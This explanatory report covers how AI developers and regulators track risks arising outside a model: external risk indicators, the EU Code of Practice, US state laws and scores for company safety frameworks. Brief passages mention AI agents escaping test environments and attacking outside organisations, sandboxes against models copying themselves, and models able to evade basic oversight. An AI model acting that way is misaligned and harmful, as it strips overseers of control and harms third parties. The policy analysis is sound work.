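# How AI developers monitor risks that arise outside their own models, and adjust their safety thresholds

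## Why can the risk from an AI model change when the model does not?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most advanced models, such as large-scale cyberattacks and help with building biological weapons. Companies began publishing them in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

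Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must have a stated set of safeguards in place. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Developers test a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold. But how much harm the model does depends not just on its abilities but on how many people want to misuse it, what other resources they have, and how well their targets defend themselves. The test doesn't measure these other factors, and they can change after the test.

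### From risk tolerance to safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains the logic behind such thresholds. It starts from a risk tolerance, which is the most risk that a developer or society will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity over some period. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, and that developers should write down their own until regulators do.

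A developer cannot directly measure the yearly probability of a disaster, so it needs quantities it can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable signal that stands in for the level of risk, such as a score on a test of hacking skill. Each KRI is paired with a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable target that the safeguards must meet once the KRI reaches its threshold. A KCI might be a limit on how many times a month users trick the model into ignoring its safety training. If the developer cannot bring its safeguards up to the required level, it must pause development until it can.

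The paper's fictional worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions in which the contestant has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The subjects include cryptography, web security and reverse engineering, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Campos and colleagues write that if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain security level 3, on a scale that grades how hard the model is to steal, to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The Cybench score is the KRI, the security level is the KCI, and the 1% chance of $500 million in damage is the risk tolerance. Any two of these determine the third, so a developer with weaker security would have to stop at a lower score or acknowledge a higher tolerance. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that such numerical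 links are not easy to establish with current methods.

A developer can set an alert threshold at a lower score, such as 50%, so that it has warning before a model reaches 60%. The ten percentage points in between are its safety buffer.

Real scores have since passed the example's 60% threshold. On a subset of 33 Cybench challenges, with three attempts at each, the best systems went from under 20% to above 80% in two years, according to *CT0* (2026). Anthropic reported a perfect first-attempt score for its Claude Mythos Preview model in its *System Card* (2026). A developer still using the 60% threshold would learn nothing more from it, however much the danger grew or shrank. The developer could move to a harder test, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points to newer ones, such as ExploitBench, that still separate the strongest models. A harder test would provide new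 information about the model but none about the attackers.

### The assumptions inside a threshold

Campos and colleagues propose that experts arrive at a figure like 60% by breaking an attack into steps and estimating the odds of each. One option is a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the others' answers. The experts might say which hacking task a model would have to manage to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. Their answers assume the skills such groups have now and the defences companies have now, so any test score based on those answers rests on the same assumptions.

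Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts expect 100 groups a year to attempt a $500 million attack with the help of a model that scores 60%, and give each group a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is just under 1%, which is within the developer's tolerance of 1%. If 300 groups try the next year, the chance rises to close to 3%. The risk is then about three times the developer's tolerance, although the model's score and the security around it have not changed.

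Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express risk as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. A test of hacking skill bears most directly on the chance of success, and covers only the attacker's side of it. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, likewise treat capabilities as sources of risk and argue that the risk itself depends on how capabilities, attackers and the weaknesses of real systems interact. On this view, the same capability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) attributes to differences in safeguards and in the threat landscape.

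Developers still have reasons to set thresholds on capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares capability with two alternatives. The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless. A threshold on risk itself would be the most direct, but developers lack the historical data to estimate risk reliably. Capability is a compromise between the two, though the Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people end up using a system. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) also recommends capability as a proxy for real-world risk, because a full threat model has so many parts.

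This is a decent argument about what to measure first, but not a reason to think the proxy will stay accurate over time. A developer might try to avoid this problem by setting its thresholds for the worst conditions it can imagine, with well-funded attackers and careless targets. It would then pay for safeguards it might not need for years, and would still have to check periodically whether real conditions had become worse than it imagined.

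### What can move

The risk from an unchanged AI model can rise if the number of attackers grows or each attacks more often. Jackson and colleagues describe a family of cyber risk models that estimate the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the odds of success at each step, and the size of the harm. An AI model can attract new attackers by making the work easier. A series of large ransom payments can also attract them, but a developer's tests would not detect that.

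Attackers also differ in skill and money, and those with more money can get better performance from the same model by paying for it to work through more text per task. Developers usually charge for this text by the token, which is a fragment of a word. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave models ten to a thousand times as many tokens per task as published evaluations typically allow. Scores rose substantially on several tests, including those for cybersecurity, and on some they kept rising well past the point at which evaluators usually stop. McFadyen and colleagues treat scores at high token budgets as a guide to what well-resourced actors could achieve, and scores at low budgets as a guide to misuse by people with less. If tokens get cheaper, attackers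 can afford more of them and get better performance from the same model.

A model's risk can also change with the tools around it. Scaffolding is software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and work through a long task in stages. Campos and colleagues class it, along with prompting techniques and external tools, as a "post-training enhancement", which can make a model more capable without further training. An outsider may write the scaffold months after the developer has finished testing the model.

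Other developers also affect the risk. If one company turns an attacker away, the attacker can try a rival or download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writing that its framework can effectively reduce risk to society only if all the relevant organisations offer similar protection.

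Society's defences can strengthen or weaken. If companies patch their software faster, an unchanged model becomes less dangerous. For biology, the main barriers may be physical. *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives the case of a person who obtains the molecular structure of a virus from a model but still needs a laboratory to make the virus. If laboratory services became easier to order, that barrier would shrink even if the model's biology scores did not change.

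The developer has more control over who uses the model than over any other factor. A few hundred vetted testers present less danger than the general public. Anterola and colleagues express this as a multiplier on harm, set at 1 for public access through the developer's own servers. The multiplier is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 for open weights, since users can remove the safety training and build the model into their own attack tools. These values are the researchers' own illustrative judgements, and they rate the evidence for this part of their risk model as the weakest.

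### Base rate, uplift and marginal risk

A base rate is how often an event happens in a given period, before counting the effect of the model in question. If criminals using their existing tools shut down 20 hospitals a year, the base rate is 20 a year.

Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's chance of causing harm. If a novice would succeed in an attack one time in 100 unaided and three times in 100 with the model, the uplift is two percentage points.

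Marginal risk is the risk a model adds, given the other tools available. If the same novice could already reach three in 100 with a free open-weight model, the new model adds almost nothing, even though its uplift over working unaided is still two points. A rival's release can therefore increase the total number of attacks while reducing the marginal risk of other developers' models.

Because the choice of comparison matters, some companies use a fixed one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. A fixed comparison keeps the threshold from rising each time a competitor releases a stronger model, but it gives the developer no information about how many people are trying to cause harm.

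To detect such a change in risk, a developer needs evidence gathered by means other than testing the model, such as literature reviews and incident data. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls this model-independent information. A police count of ransomware attacks on hospitals would be an example. If a developer regularly tracks such a figure to gauge the level of risk, the figure is an external indicator, meaning a key risk indicator (KRI) measured outside the developer's own models. For example, the developer could track how many of those attacks involved criminals using AI.

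### Watching the world and watching the model

Developers can also monitor their own models after release by reading usage logs, counting successful attempts to get round the safeguards and investigating suspicious accounts. This post-deployment monitoring covers only what people do with that developer's model, while information about the world includes people who have never used it. A month with little misuse in the logs could mean that criminals have lost interest in AI or that they have moved to a competitor's model, and the developer cannot tell which from the logs alone.

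The two kinds of evidence overlap when misuse of the developer's own model becomes public. Suppose the police report that a fraud ring wrote its messages with a named company's chatbot. For that company, the report is evidence that a safeguard failed. It also adds a case to the public count of AI-assisted crimes, so a developer that combines that count with cases from its own logs may count this one twice.

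Campos and colleagues suggest that developers use their logs to track real-world incidents, and add new safeguards once cyber incidents caused by language models pass a set level. It will often be hard to tell whether a model caused an incident. Jackson and colleagues report that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. A developer that has released open weights also has no logs for the copies other people run, so it depends on outside evidence for much of what it would otherwise learn from monitoring.

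### Where the idea comes from

Campos and colleagues call model capability the most important risk indicator, and add in a single sentence that developers should also identify and monitor external key risk indicators (KRIs). They give two examples: increased use of language models for cybercrime, and changes in the tools and scaffolding that people use with the models. They cite no source for the idea, and they don't set a threshold value or a matching control for either example, though their own scheme calls for both.

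Other parts of the paper draw openly on older industries. Its approach to risk modelling comes from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use event trees to trace an initial fault forward to its consequences and fault trees to trace a failure back to its causes. Its management structure, with a chief risk officer and a central risk team, comes from enterprise risk management, the practice of overseeing all of a company's risks together. The closest precedent for the external indicator is probably "control and monitoring", the step in which an organisation keeps watching the risks it has identified and checks whether its countermeasures work. Raz and Hillson's 2005 review of risk-management standards listed it as the last of five steps that most industries share, after planning, identification, analysis and treatment.

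Aviation safety is only a loose analogy for AI misuse. The Frontier Model Forum observes that aviation regulators can set limits from long records of well-understood failures. Metal fatigue also does not depend on what rival manufacturers release, but the risk of AI misuse can, because criminals respond to what is on the market.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) turns the paper into a checklist for company policies and expands this requirement. It says that the threat landscape may change, and call for updated safeguards, even if a model's capabilities remain constant. Its version of the requirement adds the population that a model reaches and uses the external indicator to trigger suitable key control indicators (KCIs). As with the Cybench score, the developer must respond in a stated way once the external indicator passes a certain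 level.

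## What do laws and codes require developers to find out?

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 details how they can do this. Its Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

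Signing the Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission presents it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and explains that developers that don't sign have to show this by other means. Even for signatories, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

### The eight methods in Measure 3.1

Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather model-independent information about each systemic risk. The glossary defines this as information that isn't tied to a specific model but can help in assessing several. The measure gives eight example methods for gathering it.

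A developer worried about ransomware could use most of the methods on the list. Web searches, including the techniques investigators use on public material, might turn up criminals recommending a particular chatbot to each other. A literature review would find papers on how well models write malicious code. A market analysis would show what other models on sale can do, and so what a criminal could do without the developer's model. Incident databases would show roughly how many hospitals criminals attacked last year, although such records have large gaps. Forecasts of general trends, such as the growth of computing power, would help the developer guess when cheaper models will be able to do the same work. It could also interview experts or convene a panel of them. The last method on the list is to survey or consult ordinary people, for example about how models affect vulnerable groups.

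The remaining method, reviewing training data for signs of poisoning or tampering, is odd because it concerns what went into the developer's own model. It may be on the list because one dataset can be used to train several models, which would fit the glossary's definition. Still, a developer could review its training data thoroughly and learn nothing about attackers.

The eight are only examples, so a signatory can leave some out. The search must be as broad and deep as is "appropriate for the systemic risk", but Measure 3.1 doesn't set how often to repeat it or require the developer to track any particular figure over time. A developer that reviewed the literature before each release would have some model-independent information but no external indicator. However, the glossary ties "appropriate" to best practice or better, and defines best practice by what developers of such models accept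 among themselves. So if the leading companies began to track attack counts, the others might have to do the same.

### Where the information goes

If a developer discovers that ransomware gangs have started using a rival's model in a tool that scans hospital networks for weaknesses, it should account for this at several points in its risk assessment.

The discovery is first relevant under Measure 2.1, where the developer lists risks. Cyberattacks are already one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so the discovery matters more for the next task, analysing where each risk comes from. An appendix lists possible sources. Most are properties of the model, but one is the balance between attack and defence, including the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". Another is the vulnerability of the setting in which the model might do harm. These are largely the conditions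 that a capability test leaves out. Under Measure 2.2, the developer then writes scenarios for how each risk might lead to harm.

Under Measure 3.2, developers must draw on model-independent information when designing tests of the model. An appendix requires testers to be at least as good at getting performance out of the model as the people who would misuse it in the relevant scenario. They must also test the model the way people are likely to use it, including with the tools that already surround similar models. Our developer would therefore need to test its own model with a comparable network scanner. If that raised the score, the model might cross a capability threshold without having changed. Outside information probably has a firmer effect here than through any other route in the Code.

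The developer next models the risk (Measure 3.3) and estimates its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). Both steps must take into account the information it has gathered. Signatories may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", as a cell in a grid (for example, "unlikely" and "high impact"), or as ranges of probability and of damage in euros. This choice affects how sensitive the estimate is to outside events. If the number of gangs attempting an attack triples, a numerical estimate should rise, but a risk rated "moderate" may keep that rating.

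Finally, under Measure 4.1, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It compares the model with "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of capability thresholds, and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for changes in the sources of risk. The Code's example is a model that becomes more capable after its assessment, but the appendix also counts the number and motivation of attackers as a source, so the margin presumably has to leave room for more attackers as well.

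If the risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer must act before going any further. It withholds the model, restricts access to it, withdraws it or recalls it, as necessary. It also adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

### When a developer has to look again

Measure 1.1 also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys, forecasts and estimates they have produced with other developers. The estimates cover only the signatory's own models, so they don't show when a rival's model or an open-weight model will exceed that tier.

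A signatory must reassess its whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. One example of such grounds in Measure 1.3 is a serious incident or near miss with another company's "similar model" that suggests the risk from the signatory's own model is unacceptable. A similar model is one that the signatory assumes, based on public or private information, to have much the same abilities and tendencies as its own. So if one company's model breaks out of a test environment and attacks an outside organisation, a second company with a similar model may have to reassess its framework.

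Measure 7.6 sets similar triggers for the Model Report, in which a developer explains to the AI Office why releasing a particular model is justified. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that oversees such models. The developer must update the report if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. The grounds include incidents with similar models, changes in how people use the model, and any development suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. The last is broad enough to cover a surge in attacks.

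The developer must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months for its most capable models, but it can skip this if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". (Affordances are roughly what a model's setting lets it do, such as which tools it can use.) This exemption is strange given how many sources of risk the Code recognizes. It lets the developer skip the regular check when the model has stayed the same but the world has changed, which is the one case where outside information would be the only sign of trouble. The other triggers still apply, but they depend on the developer noticing that something has happened.

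### Taking information into account

These measures are weakly worded. Outside information must "inform" the tests, and the developer must "take into account" what it found when it models the risk, estimates it and judges whether it is acceptable. None specifies how much, or in which direction, an outside change should move a tier. Tiers must be based on model capabilities, and signatories *may* add risk estimates or other metrics. A developer could therefore learn that attacks had tripled, record this, and conclude that its tiers were still right.

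The developer would have to defend that conclusion, since the Model Report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risk. But the AI Office would see much more of the testing than of the search for outside evidence. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It has no equivalent requirement for model-independent information. The developer must still describe how it identified and analysed the risks, and an official could ask for more.

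This vagueness is defensible, because the drafters had no agreed formula for turning an attack count into a threshold, and writing a bad formula into the Code could be worse than having none.

Developers can get around this problem through Measure 7.2, under which they must list in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions that would make their justification no longer hold. In the invented example, 100 groups a year attempt a major attack and the risk is just within the developer's tolerance. The developer could write that its justification holds only while the number stays at or below 100. If the number rose to 150, a listed condition would be met. Under Measure 7.6, this is one of the grounds for updating the report, all of which also trigger a full new risk assessment.

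This would be the closest thing the Code makes possible to an external indicator with a threshold and a required response. But the developer chooses the conditions, so it could choose to list only changes to its own model. The required response is also just a fresh assessment, whereas Campos and colleagues propose linking the indicator to a specific target for the safeguards.

### An outside event that removes a duty

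In one place, the Code makes a signatory's obligations depend automatically on what others have released. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. At a minimum, they must plan for an attack by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. But a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

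If a company's model is slightly better than the best open-weight model, Commitment 6 requires the company to secure it. That duty ends, without a new risk estimate or anyone's approval, when another developer releases a stronger open-weight model. The drafters don't explain the rule, but the reasoning is presumably that a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one available for free.

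This exemption makes sense for theft by people who just want a capable model. But it doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, so it is unclear whether the exemption applies to a model that is worse at programming than the open-weight one but better at biology. It also covers Commitment 6's measures against other risks, including checks for tampering with training data, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments that keep a model from copying itself elsewhere. A stronger open-weight model does little to make sabotage or an escape less harmful.

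The exemption doesn't apply to the safety measures in Commitment 5, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. People disagree about whether developers should relax those measures when others are less careful. The release of a strong open-weight model doesn't automatically create new duties for signatories, even if it gives attackers a better tool.

### Reporting incidents

A developer must also track serious incidents involving its own models and report them to the AI Office. Under Commitment 9, it looks for them in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, as well as in its own monitoring. Many of these sources would also contain model-independent information, so a single search could serve both purposes.

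The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

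Developers send the reports to regulators, and the Code doesn't require them to share the reports with competitors. A competitor might still benefit, because Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take into account relevant information that the AI Office passes on or publishes. If the Office noticed the same kind of attack in reports from four companies, it could warn a fifth. Whether this works depends on how much the Office chooses to share.

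### Who signed, and what the Commission has enforced

The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek aren't on the list either. The chapter's drafters expected it to concern between 5 and 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so most of the signatories are probably too small for it to matter to them.

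The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training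 data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security, so it isn't clear exactly what the larger group had to answer. Arab 48 also notes that a request doesn't establish that a company has broken the rules.

The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two such incidents, after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, adds that legal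 experts dispute whether the Act applies to these cases.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the requests as covering "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The topics she listed all concern a developer's own models rather than evidence about the wider threat, so the requests give little idea of how strictly the AI Office will interpret Measure 3.1. The AI Office did discuss a related topic with signatories in July, which was how information on the real-world use of models could support their risk assessments, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

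The AI Office also does some monitoring itself. In November it presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a review of recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If it gave developers such reviews, Measure 2.1 would require them to take the reviews into account.

### State laws in the United States

Several US states have moved to regulate the same companies, including California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315.

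California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and how the developer will revisit the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. A developer could include a rise in AI-assisted attacks among these criteria, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do so. Unlike Measure 3.1, SB 53 also doesn't require developers to look for such a rise.

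California's law does make one outside fact legally relevant. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information a model provides if substantially similar information is already publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). If a scientist publishes a dangerous method, the risk from a model repeating it may fall outside the definition, but a rival's chatbot giving the same answer would not trigger the exclusion. The EU's exemption, by contrast, can apply only if another model has been released.

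Developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. As in the EU, the duty covers only incidents involving the developer's own models. The EU's categories are broader, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt.

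New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required an annual review to account for changes in the capabilities of a developer's models and in industry best practices. Best practices are outside information, but they concern how other developers handle risk, not what attackers do. Legislators later agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the law closer to California's, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than California's.

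SB 53 makes the state responsible for some of the monitoring of the wider field. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review recent developments every year and recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents reported to it. Developers could use that summary as model-independent information, but the law doesn't require them to read it.

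## What have AI companies committed to monitor?

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises in its framework to track AI-assisted attacks therefore has some legal reason to do so. So far, companies have made few such promises, and most of them are vague.

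### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against the checklist they had built from Campos and colleagues' paper. All twelve come from companies that promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework and then did. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, made the same promise but had not published one, so they have no scores.

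The checklist has 65 criteria, which makes 780 scores in all. Each score takes one of seven values. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach that still has important gaps. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% are for increasingly thorough commitments. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four groups of criteria, and a second did it for the governance group. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

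Under criterion 2.2.1.3, a company gets credit if its key risk indicators (KRIs) "identify and monitor changes in the level of risk in the external environment". Google DeepMind scored 50% and Meta 25%. G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cohere scored 10%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, xAI, Magic and Naver scored 0%.

Even Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks scored highest overall in the study at 34% and 33%, had written nothing that Stelling and colleagues counted as monitoring changes in outside risk.

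### What earned credit

Google DeepMind received its 50% for referring to "model independent information" in its risk assessments, including its own progress at speeding up machine-learning research. Meta received its 25% for remarking that a lack of money may stop fewer people from misusing AI over time. The observation is sensible, but Meta didn't name a price it would monitor.

To score higher, a company would need measurable outside indicators tied to key control indicators (KCIs). Besides the use of AI in cyberattacks, Stelling and colleagues mention the abilities of attackers and the falling cost of getting the best performance out of a model. Meta could have built on its remark about money by tracking the cost of having a public model complete a standard hacking task and committing to stronger safeguards once that cost fell below, say, $100.

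Google DeepMind's score looks generous. The speed of its own research is evidence from something other than a model test, but it wouldn't reflect a change outside the company, such as a tripling in the number of ransomware gangs. OpenAI's framework also relies on the speed of its own research, and in more detail. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is met when a generational improvement in models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. Stelling and colleagues praised this threshold under a different criterion, on quantitative KRIs, but still gave OpenAI 0% for monitoring outside risk. If research speed doesn't count, the only basis for Google DeepMind's score is the phrase "model independent information", and 25% would be easier to defend.

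Amazon's score looks harsh compared with Meta's. Amazon's framework commits it to working with governments, experts and other companies so that its thresholds and tests "account for evolving (and potentially new) threats". Stelling and colleagues quote this sentence when scoring Amazon's risk modelling, but record finding no relevant quotes under criterion 2.2.1.3. Amazon doesn't name a signal to watch, but neither did Meta, and Amazon at least promises that its thresholds will take account of outside changes.

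The study also contradicts itself about Meta. A summary in its appendix calls Meta the only company that monitors risk outside its models' capabilities, yet Google DeepMind has twice Meta's score. A few inconsistencies are to be expected among 780 judgements, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree with some of the judgements. The difference between a score of 0% and one of 10%, or even 25%, is therefore weak evidence that one company monitors more than another. The finding that no company scored above 50% is more reliable.

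### How much the scores can tell us

Monitoring outside risk counts for very little in the study. The criterion makes up 10% of the score for KRIs, which is 30% of the score for putting a risk tolerance into practice. That score, in turn, makes up 65% of the score for risk analysis, which is a quarter of the total. As a result, a company that went from 0% to 100% on this criterion would raise its overall score by about half a percentage point. Appointing a well-resourced executive risk officer could add about 0.8 points.

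These figures are approximate, because the published subtotals don't always follow from the stated weights. For example, Meta's three KRI scores of 50%, 0% and 25% should combine to 25%, but the results table gives 33%.

A company that scored 0% may still consider the outside world, because the study gives credit for some outside information under other criteria. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how its tests match the effort real attackers would put into getting results from a model. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it repeats its tests, by time and by the growth in computing power used for training. Repeated tests can detect some outside changes indirectly. If someone publishes a better scaffold in March and the developer uses it in its tests in June, the model's score will go up. But they won't reveal that more people have started attacking hospitals.

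The study covers written commitments, and companies' practice may be better or worse. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Another company could count AI-assisted attacks every week without mentioning this in its framework. SB 53's fines give companies a reason to leave such work out, since they can't be penalized for breaking a commitment they didn't make. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

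SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third overall. The study discloses this, and G42's score of 10% for monitoring outside risk doesn't suggest favouritism on this criterion.

### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have replaced the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, published in April. The company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists no later version.

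Google DeepMind sets its main capability thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", where a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Outside information can affect the company's decisions at several points before and after a model reaches such a level.

When the company tests how close a model is to a critical level, it also reviews "model-independent information", though only "as appropriate", and it doesn't explain what this information includes. It may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". It doesn't specify whether "progress" means its own or the whole field's.

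Once a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains after it adds safeguards. It may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It may also consider the "historical incidence and severity of related events", such as data on how often people attempt to misuse models of this kind. If attempts are likely, the safeguards "would consequently have to be stronger", but they can be weaker if not.

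This is close to an external indicator. In the earlier invented example, the number of groups attempting a major attack rises from 100 a year to 300. Under version 3.1, that rise would be a reason for Google DeepMind to strengthen its safeguards. But the company hasn't set a number of attempts that counts as high, and the list of factors is only what an assessment "could take into account". Two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same 300 groups, or one could leave the groups out altogether, and both would still be following the framework.

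Version 3.1 also introduces "Tracked Capability Levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. There are two so far. A model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a significant attack. A model reaches the other if it understands its own situation and can get round basic oversight, to the point where Google DeepMind can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

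The tracked levels allow Google DeepMind to consider outside information earlier. If a model hasn't reached any level, the company will deem its risk acceptable and won't assess residual risk, the step in which it considers the history of misuse. With the new tracked level for biology, that history can now affect the safeguards on a model below the critical level. There is no tracked level for cyberattacks, so Google DeepMind considers their history only when a model reaches the critical level. This seems backwards, because cyberattacks are far more common than biological attacks and so provide much more history to learn from.

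A surge in attacks could in principle push an unchanged model over Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks, because that level depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm grows with the number of attackers. But Google DeepMind might not notice, because it commits to a full assessment before a new model's first external release, and again only for later versions whose capabilities have materially increased. After release, it "may" update its assessment of residual risk based on what it learns from monitoring, including information about incidents.

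Google DeepMind also reviews the whole framework at least once a year. It says the review may draw on, for example, its record of following the framework, high-quality research, information from industry forums and test results. It doesn't list incident data, although an industry forum could supply some.

Version 3.1 still includes the speed of Google DeepMind's own research as evidence. For most risks, the company worries that other people may put much more effort into getting results from a model than its own testers do. But it doesn't think other groups will put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress should show whether its models can speed up AI development. That is a decent reason to use the evidence for this risk, but it doesn't apply to risks that depend on criminals or terrorists.

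An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the tracked levels as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability. This is especially true of its treatment of outside information, where almost every commitment is qualified by "may", "could" or "as appropriate".

### Meta's reference class

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its earlier framework in April 2026, covers other developers in more detail. For each new frontier model, Meta outlines the abilities it expects, the computing power it plans to use and how it plans to release the model. It then looks for comparable models, from Meta and other companies, to form the new model's "reference class". Meta tests these models too, and includes the results in the preparedness report it publishes with the new model.

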